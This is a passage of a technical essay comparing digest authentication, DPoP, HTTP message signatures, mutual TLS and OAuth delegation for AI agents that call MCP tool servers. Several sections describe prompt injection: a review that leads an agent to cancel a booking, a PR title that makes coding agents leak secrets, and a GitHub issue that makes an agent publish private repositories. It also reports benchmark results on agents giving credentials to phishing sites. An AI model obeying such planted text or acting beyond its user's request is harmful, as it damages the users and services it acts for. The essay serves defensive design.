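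If the server doesn't ask for a nonce, there is no challenge, because the agent chooses every value in the proof. The server relies on the time and unique identifier in the proof instead. This suits agents that pause, because an agent that waits ten minutes for a person's approval can sign its next call with the current time, while a digest client would probably return with an expired nonce and need another round trip. However, the server then depends on the agent's clock. A server that doesn't trust its clients' clocks can put its own time into a nonce, as digest servers do.

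DPoP also lets an agent send parallel calls with one nonce, because each proof has its own identifier. Several processes can share a key without sharing a counter, since each picks identifiers at random. But the server needs more memory to catch repeats than it would with digest's nonce count. If 1,000 agents each make one call per second and the server accepts proofs for a minute, it has to store 60,000 identifiers, compared with about 1,000 counters for digest.

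Fett and colleagues require servers to limit the age of a proof, preferably to seconds or minutes, but they don't require servers to remember proof identifiers, which they acknowledge may not be feasible when several servers share an address but no memory. If a server accepts proofs for five minutes and doesn't track identifiers, a thief who copies the token and proof from a gateway's log at 12:02 can therefore book a second cabin. A digest server that checks only the nonce's age has the same weakness. Every genuine retry also needs a new proof with a new identifier, so the server can't use identifiers to detect that an agent has booked the same cabin twice after a timeout.

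### Proofs made in advance

A client can put any timestamp in a proof, including a future one. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs with future timestamps on a bank computer and copies them to another machine. The private key never leaves the bank, but the employee can use the proofs elsewhere and avoid the bank's audit controls. A valid proof therefore doesn't show that the sender has the key.

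The same could happen to an agent whose key is in a hardware module. Malicious code on the agent's machine couldn't copy the key, but it could use the module to sign proofs dated hours ahead and send them elsewhere with the token. The proofs would keep working after the code was removed.

Token expiry and nonces both limit this. Each proof contains the hash of one token, so it is useless once that token expires, and nobody can make a proof for a token that doesn't exist yet. Fett and colleagues therefore advise against long-lived tokens on servers that don't use nonces. If the cabin server replaces its nonce every five minutes and attackers can't predict the next one, proofs made in advance stop working within minutes, even if the token lasts all day.

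Nonces don't help while malicious code is still running, because it can get a signature for each new nonce. They also don't help against a misled agent that signs a harmful request with its own key.

### What the signature leaves out

A DPoP proof covers the method and the address but not the body or the other headers. On an MCP server it therefore has the same gap as digest's `auth`, and an agent's proof for `check_availability` is also valid with a body that calls `cancel_booking`. Fett and colleagues left the body out because software along the way often changes HTTP messages in harmless ways, so the sender and receiver would have to agree on a standard form before they could sign and check one. They require HTTPS to protect the rest of the message, but HTTPS doesn't stop a gateway from changing the body.

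RFC 9449 allows extra fields in a proof, so a service and its clients could agree to add a hash of the body. Clients that didn't know about the agreement would fail, and the RFC doesn't define a standard name for the field.

DPoP alone doesn't identify the agent either. It shows that the sender has the same key as whoever obtained the token, and the authorization server has to find out who that was. Fett and colleagues say a valid proof is not enough on its own to grant access.

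### DPoP beside digest

| Purpose | Digest | DPoP |
|---|---|---|
| agent's secret | password or H(A1) | private key |
| what the tool server stores | H(A1), which is enough to log in | no secret; it needs the authorization server's public key or a way to ask about tokens |
| server's fresh value | `nonce`, always | `nonce`, if the server asks for one |
| replacing an old nonce | 401 with `stale=true` | 401 with `use_dpop_nonce` |
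| new nonce in a successful reply | `nextnonce` | `DPoP-Nonce` |
| age of the answer | server's timestamp inside the nonce | `iat`, from the client's clock, or a timestamp in the nonce |
| recognising a repeat | `nc`, a running count | `jti`, a random identifier |
| method and address | method and `uri`, usually without the host name | `htm` and `htu`, with the host name but without the query |
| body | covered under `auth-int` | not covered |
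| permissions | separate from the scheme | in the token, which `ath` ties to the proof |
| server's own proof | `rspauth`, optional | none; HTTPS certificates do this |

DPoP's main advantages over digest are that it uses a public key and covers the full address. Digest can in theory cover the body, and it works between one client and one server with no third party. DPoP needs an authorization server to issue DPoP-bound tokens, which is a lot to set up for someone who runs one small tool server.

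Digest has no exact equivalent of the token. A digest server looks in its own records to see what `agent-7` may do, whereas a DPoP token can state that the agent may read bookings but not cancel them. DPoP is an addition to a permission system, so the comparison with digest covers only part of it.

### Workload proof tokens

The IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, has a similar design for programs that need to prove their identity. It calls a running program a workload, and Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as one. The company's identity system gives the agent a workload identity token containing the agent's name and public key. The agent then signs a short workload proof token for each message with the matching private key.

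The proof token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the identity token. It may also contain hashes of other tokens, such as one that describes the transaction. The agent sends the proof token in an HTTP header called `Workload-Proof-Token`, but the format doesn't depend on HTTP, so programs could also use it with message systems such as Kafka.

This closely resembles DPoP. The main difference is that the identity token identifies the calling program, while a DPoP-bound access token specifies what the caller may do. An agent could use its workload identity to get an access token and then present that token to the tool server.

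The fields that Kasselman and colleagues list don't include a server nonce or a hash of the body. Without a nonce, the recipient has to rely on the expiry time and the identifier, and proofs made in advance would again be a problem unless the recipient limited how far ahead the expiry time could be. The design is still a draft.

### HTTP message signatures

HTTP message signatures (RFC 9421) let the sender choose which parts of a message to sign. Under WIMSE's draft profile for workloads, the agent must sign certain parts, including the method, the path and query, its identity token and a hash of the body. The server can also sign its reply.

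The body hash makes this the closest of these methods to digest's `auth-int`. It also closes the gap that matters most for MCP, because a signature on a call to `check_availability` isn't valid for a body that calls `cancel_booking`. A signed reply would let the agent check that nobody had changed the result in transit, which digest attempts with `rspauth`.

Signers can choose which components to sign, so they can leave out important ones. Kasselman and colleagues warn that signing the component called `@request-target` protects only the path and query. The method, scheme and host name need separate entries. If a developer signs the path and body but forgets the host name, a signature for `/mcp` might also be valid at another server that has the same path and trusts the same key. A server must therefore check both that the signature is valid and that it covers every component the server requires.

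The signature standard doesn't cover how an agent gets permission to do anything. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Bormann, 2026) describes a way to tie OAuth access tokens to a client's key and use these signatures in place of DPoP proofs. An MCP server could then have OAuth permissions and body protection in one scheme. The document is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed.

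### Mutual TLS and the gateway problem

In mutual TLS, where both sides present certificates, the agent signs while the encrypted connection is being set up, rather than in each request. The signature covers the setup messages, which include fresh random values from both sides, so this is also a challenge-response scheme. The connection's encryption then protects every request, including the body, and a thief cannot use a token tied to the certificate on another connection.

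Fett and colleagues write that methods built on TLS can protect messages more strongly than DPoP, which they designed for places where mutual TLS is awkward. Browsers handle client certificates through clumsy dialogs, and token binding, an earlier plan to tie tokens to connections, never got enough browser support. The dialogs aren't a problem for agents, whose obstacle to using mutual TLS is usually the network between them and the server.

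Gateways often end the encrypted connection before it reaches the tool server, and Kasselman and colleagues add that serverless platforms can hide the caller's certificate from the program. They consider mutual TLS particularly suitable for deployments that need a protected connection, authentication of both ends and short-lived workload identities. Service meshes, which manage traffic between a company's own programs, already use it.

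The differences show up when the agent's call to the cabin server passes through a gateway that decrypts it:

| Method | Who verifies the agent's key | If the gateway changes the address | If the gateway changes the body | If a thief copies the request from the gateway's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | cabin server | it refuses, unless it knows the address that the agent used | it accepts | works until the proof expires, or not at all if the server tracks identifiers |
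| workload proof token | cabin server | it refuses, unless it accepts the original recipient name | it accepts | same as DPoP |
| HTTP message signature with a body hash | cabin server | it refuses, if the signature covers the changed part | it refuses | same as DPoP, if the server limits the signature's age |
| mutual TLS | gateway only | no effect on the login | no effect on the login | doesn't work without the agent's key |

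With mutual TLS, the cabin server has to rely on the gateway to identify which agent called. That may be fine when the same company runs both. When an outside service runs the gateway, a signature inside the request is safer because the cabin server can check it directly. A company can also use both methods, with mutual TLS on each connection and a signed proof passed from the agent to the cabin server.

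A gateway that edits tool arguments breaks an HTTP message signature, just as it breaks `auth-int`. A DPoP proof stays valid after the edit only because it doesn't protect the arguments.

### Signed challenges in the browser

Browsers have had a related problem with cookies, which are also bearer credentials. According to IT Brew (2025), the identity company Okta disclosed in November 2023 that an intruder had reached its customer-support system and found HTTP Archive files, which are recordings of browser traffic. The files contained session tokens that a thief could use to take over customers' logins.

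On 29 July 2025, Google announced a beta version of Device Bound Session Credentials for Chrome on Windows. The browser creates a key pair for each login session, in the computer's security chip where possible, and the website gives it a short-lived cookie. To get the next cookie, the browser signs a challenge from the site. A thief can use a stolen cookie until it expires but can't renew it.

Device-bound sessions are less strict than DPoP, since the browser signs when it renews the cookie rather than for every request, but websites can keep their ordinary cookie checks for everything else. The FIDO Alliance (2025), the industry group behind passkeys, says device-bound sessions protect browser cookies, while DPoP protects OAuth grants. It recommends combining methods, because attackers who can't get through a strong login will try to steal the credentials it produces.

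### Whether agents need something new

Kasselman and colleagues think that agents mostly need existing standards. They argue that many teams are building agent authentication in isolation, often unaware of earlier work, which will lead to incompatible systems and repeated effort. They say an agent should have a short-lived credential with its own key, issued by the platform when the agent starts. It should authenticate with mutual TLS, workload proofs or HTTP message signatures, and use OAuth for permissions. They call static API keys an "antipattern" because the keys carry no identity, tend to last a long time and are hard to replace.

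The argument is persuasive for remote tool servers, which are ordinary HTTP services. A new scheme would face the same problems with clocks, repeated requests and gateways, and its designers would have to solve them again. But "existing standards" is a little generous, because the WIMSE proof token and the WIMSE profile for HTTP signatures are drafts, and Kasselman and colleagues themselves include emerging specifications in their plan. Campbell, one of those colleagues, helped write DPoP, so the group knows the older standards well and has some stake in them.

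Other people have published new designs. These are individual drafts with no formal standing at the IETF, and anyone may submit one.

*JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes a scheme called EPOP. DPoP proofs contain an HTTP method and address, which don't exist in systems such as Kafka or MQTT, a messaging protocol for small devices. EPOP puts the credential and the proof into one signed envelope that can travel over any of these systems. The May draft also lists MCP. The client derives the nonce itself, so it doesn't have to wait for the server to send one.

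That saves a round trip, but DPoP's nonce blocks proofs made in advance only because the client can't predict it. A nonce that the client computes alone wouldn't block them unless it depended on something the client couldn't know far in advance. The benefit for MCP also seems small at present, because remote MCP servers use HTTP, where DPoP already works, and a local server is a subprocess that the agent starts. DPoP can avoid most of the extra round trips as well, since a server can send the next nonce with each successful reply.

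The August draft of *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) wraps each MCP message in a signed envelope, adds replay protection and gives agents a cryptographic "passport" for one origin. It also has servers sign their tool definitions so that clients can detect changes to them. None of the other methods here does this by default. Because the signature covers the message, the design would distinguish an availability check from a cancellation. But both client and server would need to support MCPS, and HTTP message signatures can already protect the body in a form that other web services can use too.

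### How far adoption has got

OAuth software increasingly supports DPoP. Okta announced support in 2023. Keycloak, an open-source login server, had a preview from version 23, and *Official Support for DPoP in Keycloak 26.4* (Graziano, 2025) announced full support in October 2025.

Google supports DPoP only in part. In its *DPoP Adoption Guide*, the client uses DPoP when it logs in and when it renews its access, and Google ties the refresh token, a long-lived credential for getting new access tokens, to the client's key. The access tokens are still of type `Bearer`, and in the guide's examples they last just under an hour. Someone who copies an access token from a tool server's log can therefore use it until it expires, but someone who steals the refresh token from the agent's storage can't use it without the key.

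This is a sensible place to start, because the APIs that receive access tokens don't have to change. It might have limited a theft like the one at Drift, where the intruder took tokens from storage, but only if the private keys were stored where the intruder couldn't copy them. Google's nonces expire periodically, and Google rejects a nonce from the login step when the client first refreshes its access token. If an agent's developer doesn't handle the `use_dpop_nonce` error, the login will work but the first refresh will fail.

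Configuration mistakes can also turn the protection off. InfoQ's *Server-Side DPoP and Token Exchange in Spring Security 7* explains that applications on version 7.1 of Spring Security, a Java framework, can silently stop enforcing DPoP until the developer explicitly enables it. Genuine clients would still work, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the change. A test would have to send a token without a valid proof and check that the server refuses it.

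Clients have a similar problem with authorization servers. A server can list the signature algorithms it supports for DPoP, but the list doesn't show whether DPoP is compulsory. Smith's *OAuth Authorization Server Metadata Parameter for Requiring DPoP* proposes a setting that would indicate this. Shekh-Yusef (2026), in *Cal for adoption*, asked the IETF's OAuth working group on 3 December 2026 whether to adopt the draft.

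MCP itself still uses bearer tokens, and RFC 9449 isn't among the standards that the Model Context Protocol authorization rules build on.

Two proposals would change this. SEP-1932 would add DPoP, and SEP-1933 would add workload identity federation, which lets an agent exchange its existing cloud platform identity for a token, so nobody has to paste in an API key. In their March 2026 roadmap post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers listed both as under review but "on the horizon", outside the four areas that got most of their time. By August, the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap listed agent identity as a priority, with plans for "finalizing" DPoP and driving its adoption.

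The latest Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, still lists DPoP as work to finalize, and the working group meant to do it is only now forming. The maintainers also moved the next release of the specification from December 2026 to 30 March 2027 and warned that the roadmap isn't a firm commitment. Neither proposal was on the protocol site's list of accepted and final proposals on 26 November.

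Proposals for the March release must be final by mid-January, two and a half months before it. DPoP would have to go from review to final in about six weeks, over the holidays and with a new group in charge. That could happen, but the following release, due in September 2027, looks more likely. The maintainers could also publish DPoP as an extension, a separate document that clients and servers can choose to support.

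Even then, servers would have to upgrade one by one. A server that supports both bearer and DPoP tokens must refuse a DPoP token that arrives without a proof. But Fett and colleagues expect a server that doesn't know about DPoP to accept the same token as an ordinary bearer token. This lets operators upgrade gradually, because new clients can still use old servers. It also means that a thief who copies an agent's DPoP token for an MCP server that follows only today's rules could use it without the agent's private key.

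## Agents compared with browsers: who holds the secret and who decides to use it

On the web, a person usually operates the program that computes a digest response. RFC 7616 assigns that person tasks such as reading the realm, entering the password and heeding a warning about a weaker scheme. It describes the response as proof that "the user knows a password".

An unattended agent has nobody to do these jobs. The agent program takes over some of them, and others lapse:

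| Job | At a browser | With an unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| read the realm | a person may notice a strange name | the program copies it into the hash |
| supply the password | a person types it | the program reads a stored copy |
| replace a rejected password | a person corrects it or gets a new one | calls fail until an operator steps in |
| read a warning about a weaker scheme | a person may stop | the warning goes to a log, if anywhere |
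| decide to make the request | a person follows a link or presses a button | the model picks a tool |

People are imperfect at keeping passwords and deciding when to use them, and few would recognise a wrong realm. Shekh-Yusef and colleagues also expect the client to remember the password after the first login and answer later challenges by itself, so browser users don't approve every request either. But a browser user can memorise the password and mostly chooses which sites to visit, whereas an agent needs a stored copy and its requests depend on what the model has just read.

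Safeguards that don't require a person to read anything still work for agents. An operator can configure the client to require digest and HTTPS, and to use each password at only one address.

### The model as a reader of warnings

The model could in principle spot a suspicious login page in the user's place. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models do this. It simulated 15 invented services in a sandbox and gave each agent made-up account details and tools for opening pages and submitting forms. The phishing pages had flaws such as a misspelled address, an unencrypted connection or a certificate warning. Every phishing case had a genuine counterpart, and the benchmark counted what the agents submitted, not what they reported.

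All seven models gave account details to fake sites. When the user supplied the link and asked the agent to log in, the share of phishing cases with a leak ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. When the user only asked the agent to sort an inbox that contained a phishing email, every model leaked less but also completed fewer genuine logins. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while the share of genuine logins it left undone rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. The 88.3% is hard to interpret, because nobody had asked the agent to log in and some users would not want it to.

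The models missed unencrypted connections most often. Averaged over the two settings, Opus 4.8 leaked in 51.6% of the cases without HTTPS and in 4.7% of those with a certificate warning. When models checked a page at all, they tended to compare the host name and ignore whether the connection was encrypted, even when explicitly told to verify the domain. Those instructions did help overall, and together with a list of official addresses they cut GPT-5-mini's leaks from 71.9% to 22.4% when the user asked it to log in.

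Ordinary code can refuse an address that starts with `http://` every time, so it makes little sense to leave that check to a model.

In the test, the model held the password and typed it into the fake sites' forms. With digest, the HTTP software would have held the password and sent only a response, from which a fake site can't recover a random 128-bit password. If the client was willing to use the password at the fake site's address, the site could still relay a challenge from the real site or ask for Basic authentication.

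### Where the agent keeps its copy

The configuration files that supply local tool servers with keys are often poorly protected. Trail of Bits found in April 2025 that every account on the machine could read Claude Desktop's configuration file on macOS. The chat logs of the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf were just as exposed, and some users paste API keys into their chats. A community-made server for the design tool Figma accepted the user's token through a tool call and saved it in another file that anyone on the machine could read.

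Windows and macOS have built-in encrypted credential stores, which Trail of Bits recommends over plain files, even files that only their owner can read. But the agent still has to fetch the secret to use it, so malicious code inside the agent program can take it then.

Companies can also keep secrets in a central vault. Skverer's report describes a free tool from Astrix that fetches a secret from Amazon's vault and starts the MCP server with the secret in its environment. This keeps the secret out of the configuration file, but the running server still has it in its environment, so Skverer's claim that no exposed secrets remain on the machine is true only of the file. The secret also lasts as long and grants as much access as before.

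A stricter arrangement never gives the agent the secret. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a vault that the AI company Corvic sells. The agent names the service it wants to call, and a component outside the agent's sandbox adds the credential to the request. In the company's own test, all 16 probes met their security targets. An authenticated call to GitHub succeeded, yet the probes found no credential in the sandbox's environment variables, in a dozen likely file locations or in the request as the agent saw it. Three sites that echo whatever they receive returned no credential either. The test was small and didn't cover redirects or a compromised destination.

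One connection in the test failed because the vault put the key in the `Authorization` header, but the provider expected it in the URL. With digest, a vault like this would have to read each challenge, keep the nonce count and compute a new response, instead of attaching the same string to every call. But the agent would never handle anything reusable, even if it could see the finished headers.

Hardware offers the strongest protection against copying the secret, but it works poorly with digest authentication. Security chips generally hold a key and perform a few fixed operations with it, such as signing. A digest response is an ordinary hash of a string that begins with H(A1), so the software that builds the string must have H(A1).

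*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes hardware-held keys for agents, modelled on passkeys, the key pairs people use to log in to websites without a password. With a passkey, the browser decides which site a signature is for. In Ganesan's design, the runtime that launches the agent decides this by reading the address from the live encrypted connection. The model can request an action but can't choose the address that goes into the signature. A separate program holds one key for each agent and service, and signs only for processes that the runtime started. Ganesan hasn't yet built a full implementation, and the design doesn't cover attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine.

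### Leaks that researchers have measured

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, scans public code on GitHub every year. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files during 2025, of which 2,117 worked when the company found them. The report attributes these leaks partly to setup guides for popular MCP servers, which show users how to put a key directly into the configuration file. Developers then publish the file with the rest of their code. Deleting the file later doesn't cancel the key. In January 2026, more than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked.

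Secrets accumulate on private machines too. In late 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through software packages and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of these machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of the machines were automated build systems, not personal computers. The figures therefore don't count agents' credentials, but coding agents run on both kinds of machine.

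*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace, searched their text and code for signs of credentials, and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake secrets. Three reviewers then classified the results. The study confirmed problems in 520 skills, about 3% of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious, and the problems in the rest came from carelessness.

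Debug output caused 73.5% of the careless leaks. While testing, a developer adds a line that prints a token and forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program, the token would end up on a screen or in a log. Agent software often adds whatever a script prints to the model's context (the text the model works from), so anyone who can get the model to repeat its context can get the token.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, searched the source code of 10,655 MCP servers for similar mistakes. In 1,317 of them (12.4%), they found a path by which sensitive data could reach a log, a tool's result or an error message. These are possible leaks, since the study didn't run the servers, and the data includes contact details as well as credentials. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 3% for skills.

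Digest would make a leaked request header less harmful, including one leaked through a gateway's log. But if a debug line prints the agent's settings, the password leaks just as a token would.

*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 150 confirmed cases in which a manipulated call made an MCP server expose files outside its proper scope. Such flaws can reveal stored credentials.

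### Text that steers the model

Text that the model reads can trigger those manipulated calls. A model receives its user's instructions and the results of its tools as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions in a tool result as if the user had written them. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker only has to put the text somewhere the agent will look, such as an email, a web page or a comment on code.

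Chauhan and Revankar (2026) note in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* that agents often have credentials and untrusted text in the same context, which gives prompt injection a direct path to the credentials. Kasselman and colleagues address this risk in their July 2026 draft by requiring that the language model "MUST NOT" have access to the agent's credentials or to those that its tools need, which prevents the model from revealing them.

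Keeping the secret from the model is easy when an agent only calls remote tools, since the agent program writes the requests. It is much harder with coding agents, because a model that can run commands under the same user account as the agent program can probably read that program's configuration file. The secret therefore has to be kept out of reach of the agent's commands as well as out of the prompt.

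Ganesan collects incidents in which attackers stole secrets. In 2026, attackers used a specially written title on a proposed code change to take over several coding agents running in automated build systems. The agents had repository secrets in their environment and leaked them through the code-hosting site. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a set of programming tools, stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. That code ran directly on the machines, so it didn't need to trick an agent, but it used the AI tools it found there to search for more secrets.

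### A harmful call that passes every check

An attacker who controls what the model reads doesn't need the secret. In the example below, the cabin server has every protection that digest offers. It uses HTTPS and `auth-int`, tracks nonce counts and authenticates the agent with a random 128-bit secret, which a separate credential service holds.

Ana owns some cabins and asks her agent to summarise the latest guest reviews. One review contains text that tells the reader to cancel booking 1041. The model treats this as part of its task and picks the `cancel_booking` tool. The agent program writes the request, the credential service computes the response, and the cabin server checks it:

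| Server's check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the server know the username `agent-7`? | yes |
| Did the server issue this nonce, and is it recent? | yes, 20 seconds ago |
| Is the nonce count new? | yes, it is 9 and the last was 8 |
| Does `uri` match the address of the request? | yes, both are `/mcp` |
| Does `Mcp-Name` match the tool in the body? | yes, both name `cancel_booking` |
| Does the response match the server's own calculation, including the body? | yes |

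The server cancels the booking. Every answer in the table is correct, because `agent-7` did send this request. Nobody stole a password, replayed a message or altered a message in transit, and whoever wrote the review never contacted the cabin server's login.

Shekh-Yusef and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which a hostile proxy might trick the client into making a request that the attacker wanted. They consider this much harder than the comparable attack on Basic, where the attacker gets the password. With prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to be on the network.

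A DPoP proof or a signature from a security chip would be just as valid for the cancellation.

Theft can do more damage than misuse. A thief who copies the password can use it from any machine, at any time, until Ana or the operator replaces it. The review's author can act only through Ana's agent, with the tools it has, while it is running. Keeping the secret out of reach therefore limits the damage, but it doesn't affect which calls the agent may make. Kenney and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own vault. They rated eight threats with and without the vault, on a scale up to 25. The rating for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4 with the vault, while the rating for a credential with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the vendor's own judgement, but their order is believable.

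A 2025 case in Ganesan's collection followed this pattern on GitHub. A malicious issue (a public bug report or request) led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach. A digest password with the same permissions would have allowed the same leak, but a credential limited to the public repository would have prevented it.

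### On whose behalf

The cabin server could have stopped the cancellation if the request had shown that Ana had only asked for a summary, but a digest response has no field for what the user asked. It also names only one party, in its `username` field. If the agent logs in as Ana, the server can't distinguish her requests from the agent's. If it logs in as `agent-7`, the server can't determine whether the agent is working for Ana or for Ben.

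Digest also has no field for which actions Ana allowed or when her permission ends. A nonce expires, but the agent can get another. Ana can't use the `opaque` field to state what she approved, because the server writes it.

Sub-agents are awkward for the same reason. An agent may hand part of a task to another agent, for example one that only reads reviews, but it can't make a version of its password with fewer permissions. Either it shares its own password and the server's log shows `agent-7` for both, or an operator creates another account.

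OAuth tokens have fields for all of this. Kasselman and colleagues describe how an access token identifies the agent in `client_id`, the user in `sub`, the intended server in `aud` and the permissions in `scope`. Ana's approval at a browser might produce a token with these contents, where the permission name is invented:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "client_id": "agent-7",
  "aud": "https://cabins.example.com/mcp",
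  "scope": "reviews:read",
  "exp": 1796475600
}
```

The last line sets the permission to expire at 13:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. If the agent tries to cancel a booking with this token, the server can refuse, because the token only allows it to read reviews. The review misleads the model as much as before but can no longer harm the bookings.

For a sub-agent, OAuth has token exchange. The caller presents one token to the authorization server and receives another, which can be narrower and can name both the user and the agent now acting. After an exchange for a sub-agent called `agent-12`, the new token could say:

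```
"sub": "ana",
"act": { "sub": "agent-12", "act": { "sub": "agent-7" } }
```

The outer `act` entry is the current caller, and the inner one is the agent that delegated the work. Ganesan's design goes further by requiring each step to narrow the permissions. A person signs a mandate that lists the services, actions and end date. A sub-agent's mandate may not exceed its parent's, and the person can require fresh approval for particular actions.

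Kasselman and colleagues also cover approval during a task. The authorization server can request the user's consent on another device, for example through a phone notification. A confirmation box in the agent's own window isn't enough, because the permission has to come from the authorization server. They admit that such approvals may need more design work.

All of this is only as good as the permissions people choose. If Ana's token also allowed cancellations, because she sometimes wants them, the review would succeed again. Kasselman and colleagues expect someone to translate the user's request into specific permissions before the agent starts, but their draft doesn't include a method. That is a large gap, since "look after my cabins this week" could reasonably include reading, booking and cancelling.

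Digest can largely be defended on the grounds that authentication was never meant to do any of this. Kasselman and colleagues themselves treat authorization as a separate layer built on top of authentication. Mutual TLS doesn't record what Ana approved either. For one company with a few agents, the digest server's own records of what each agent may do can be enough.

Those records become hard to maintain when the agents, users and tool servers belong to different organisations. Each server then needs some other way to receive the details of every delegation, and a new sub-agent needs an entry before it can start. An OAuth token carries those delegation details.

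An operator also can't easily combine digest authentication with MCP's access tokens, because both must go in the `Authorization` header, which HTTP limits to one set of credentials. DPoP avoids this clash by using a separate header.
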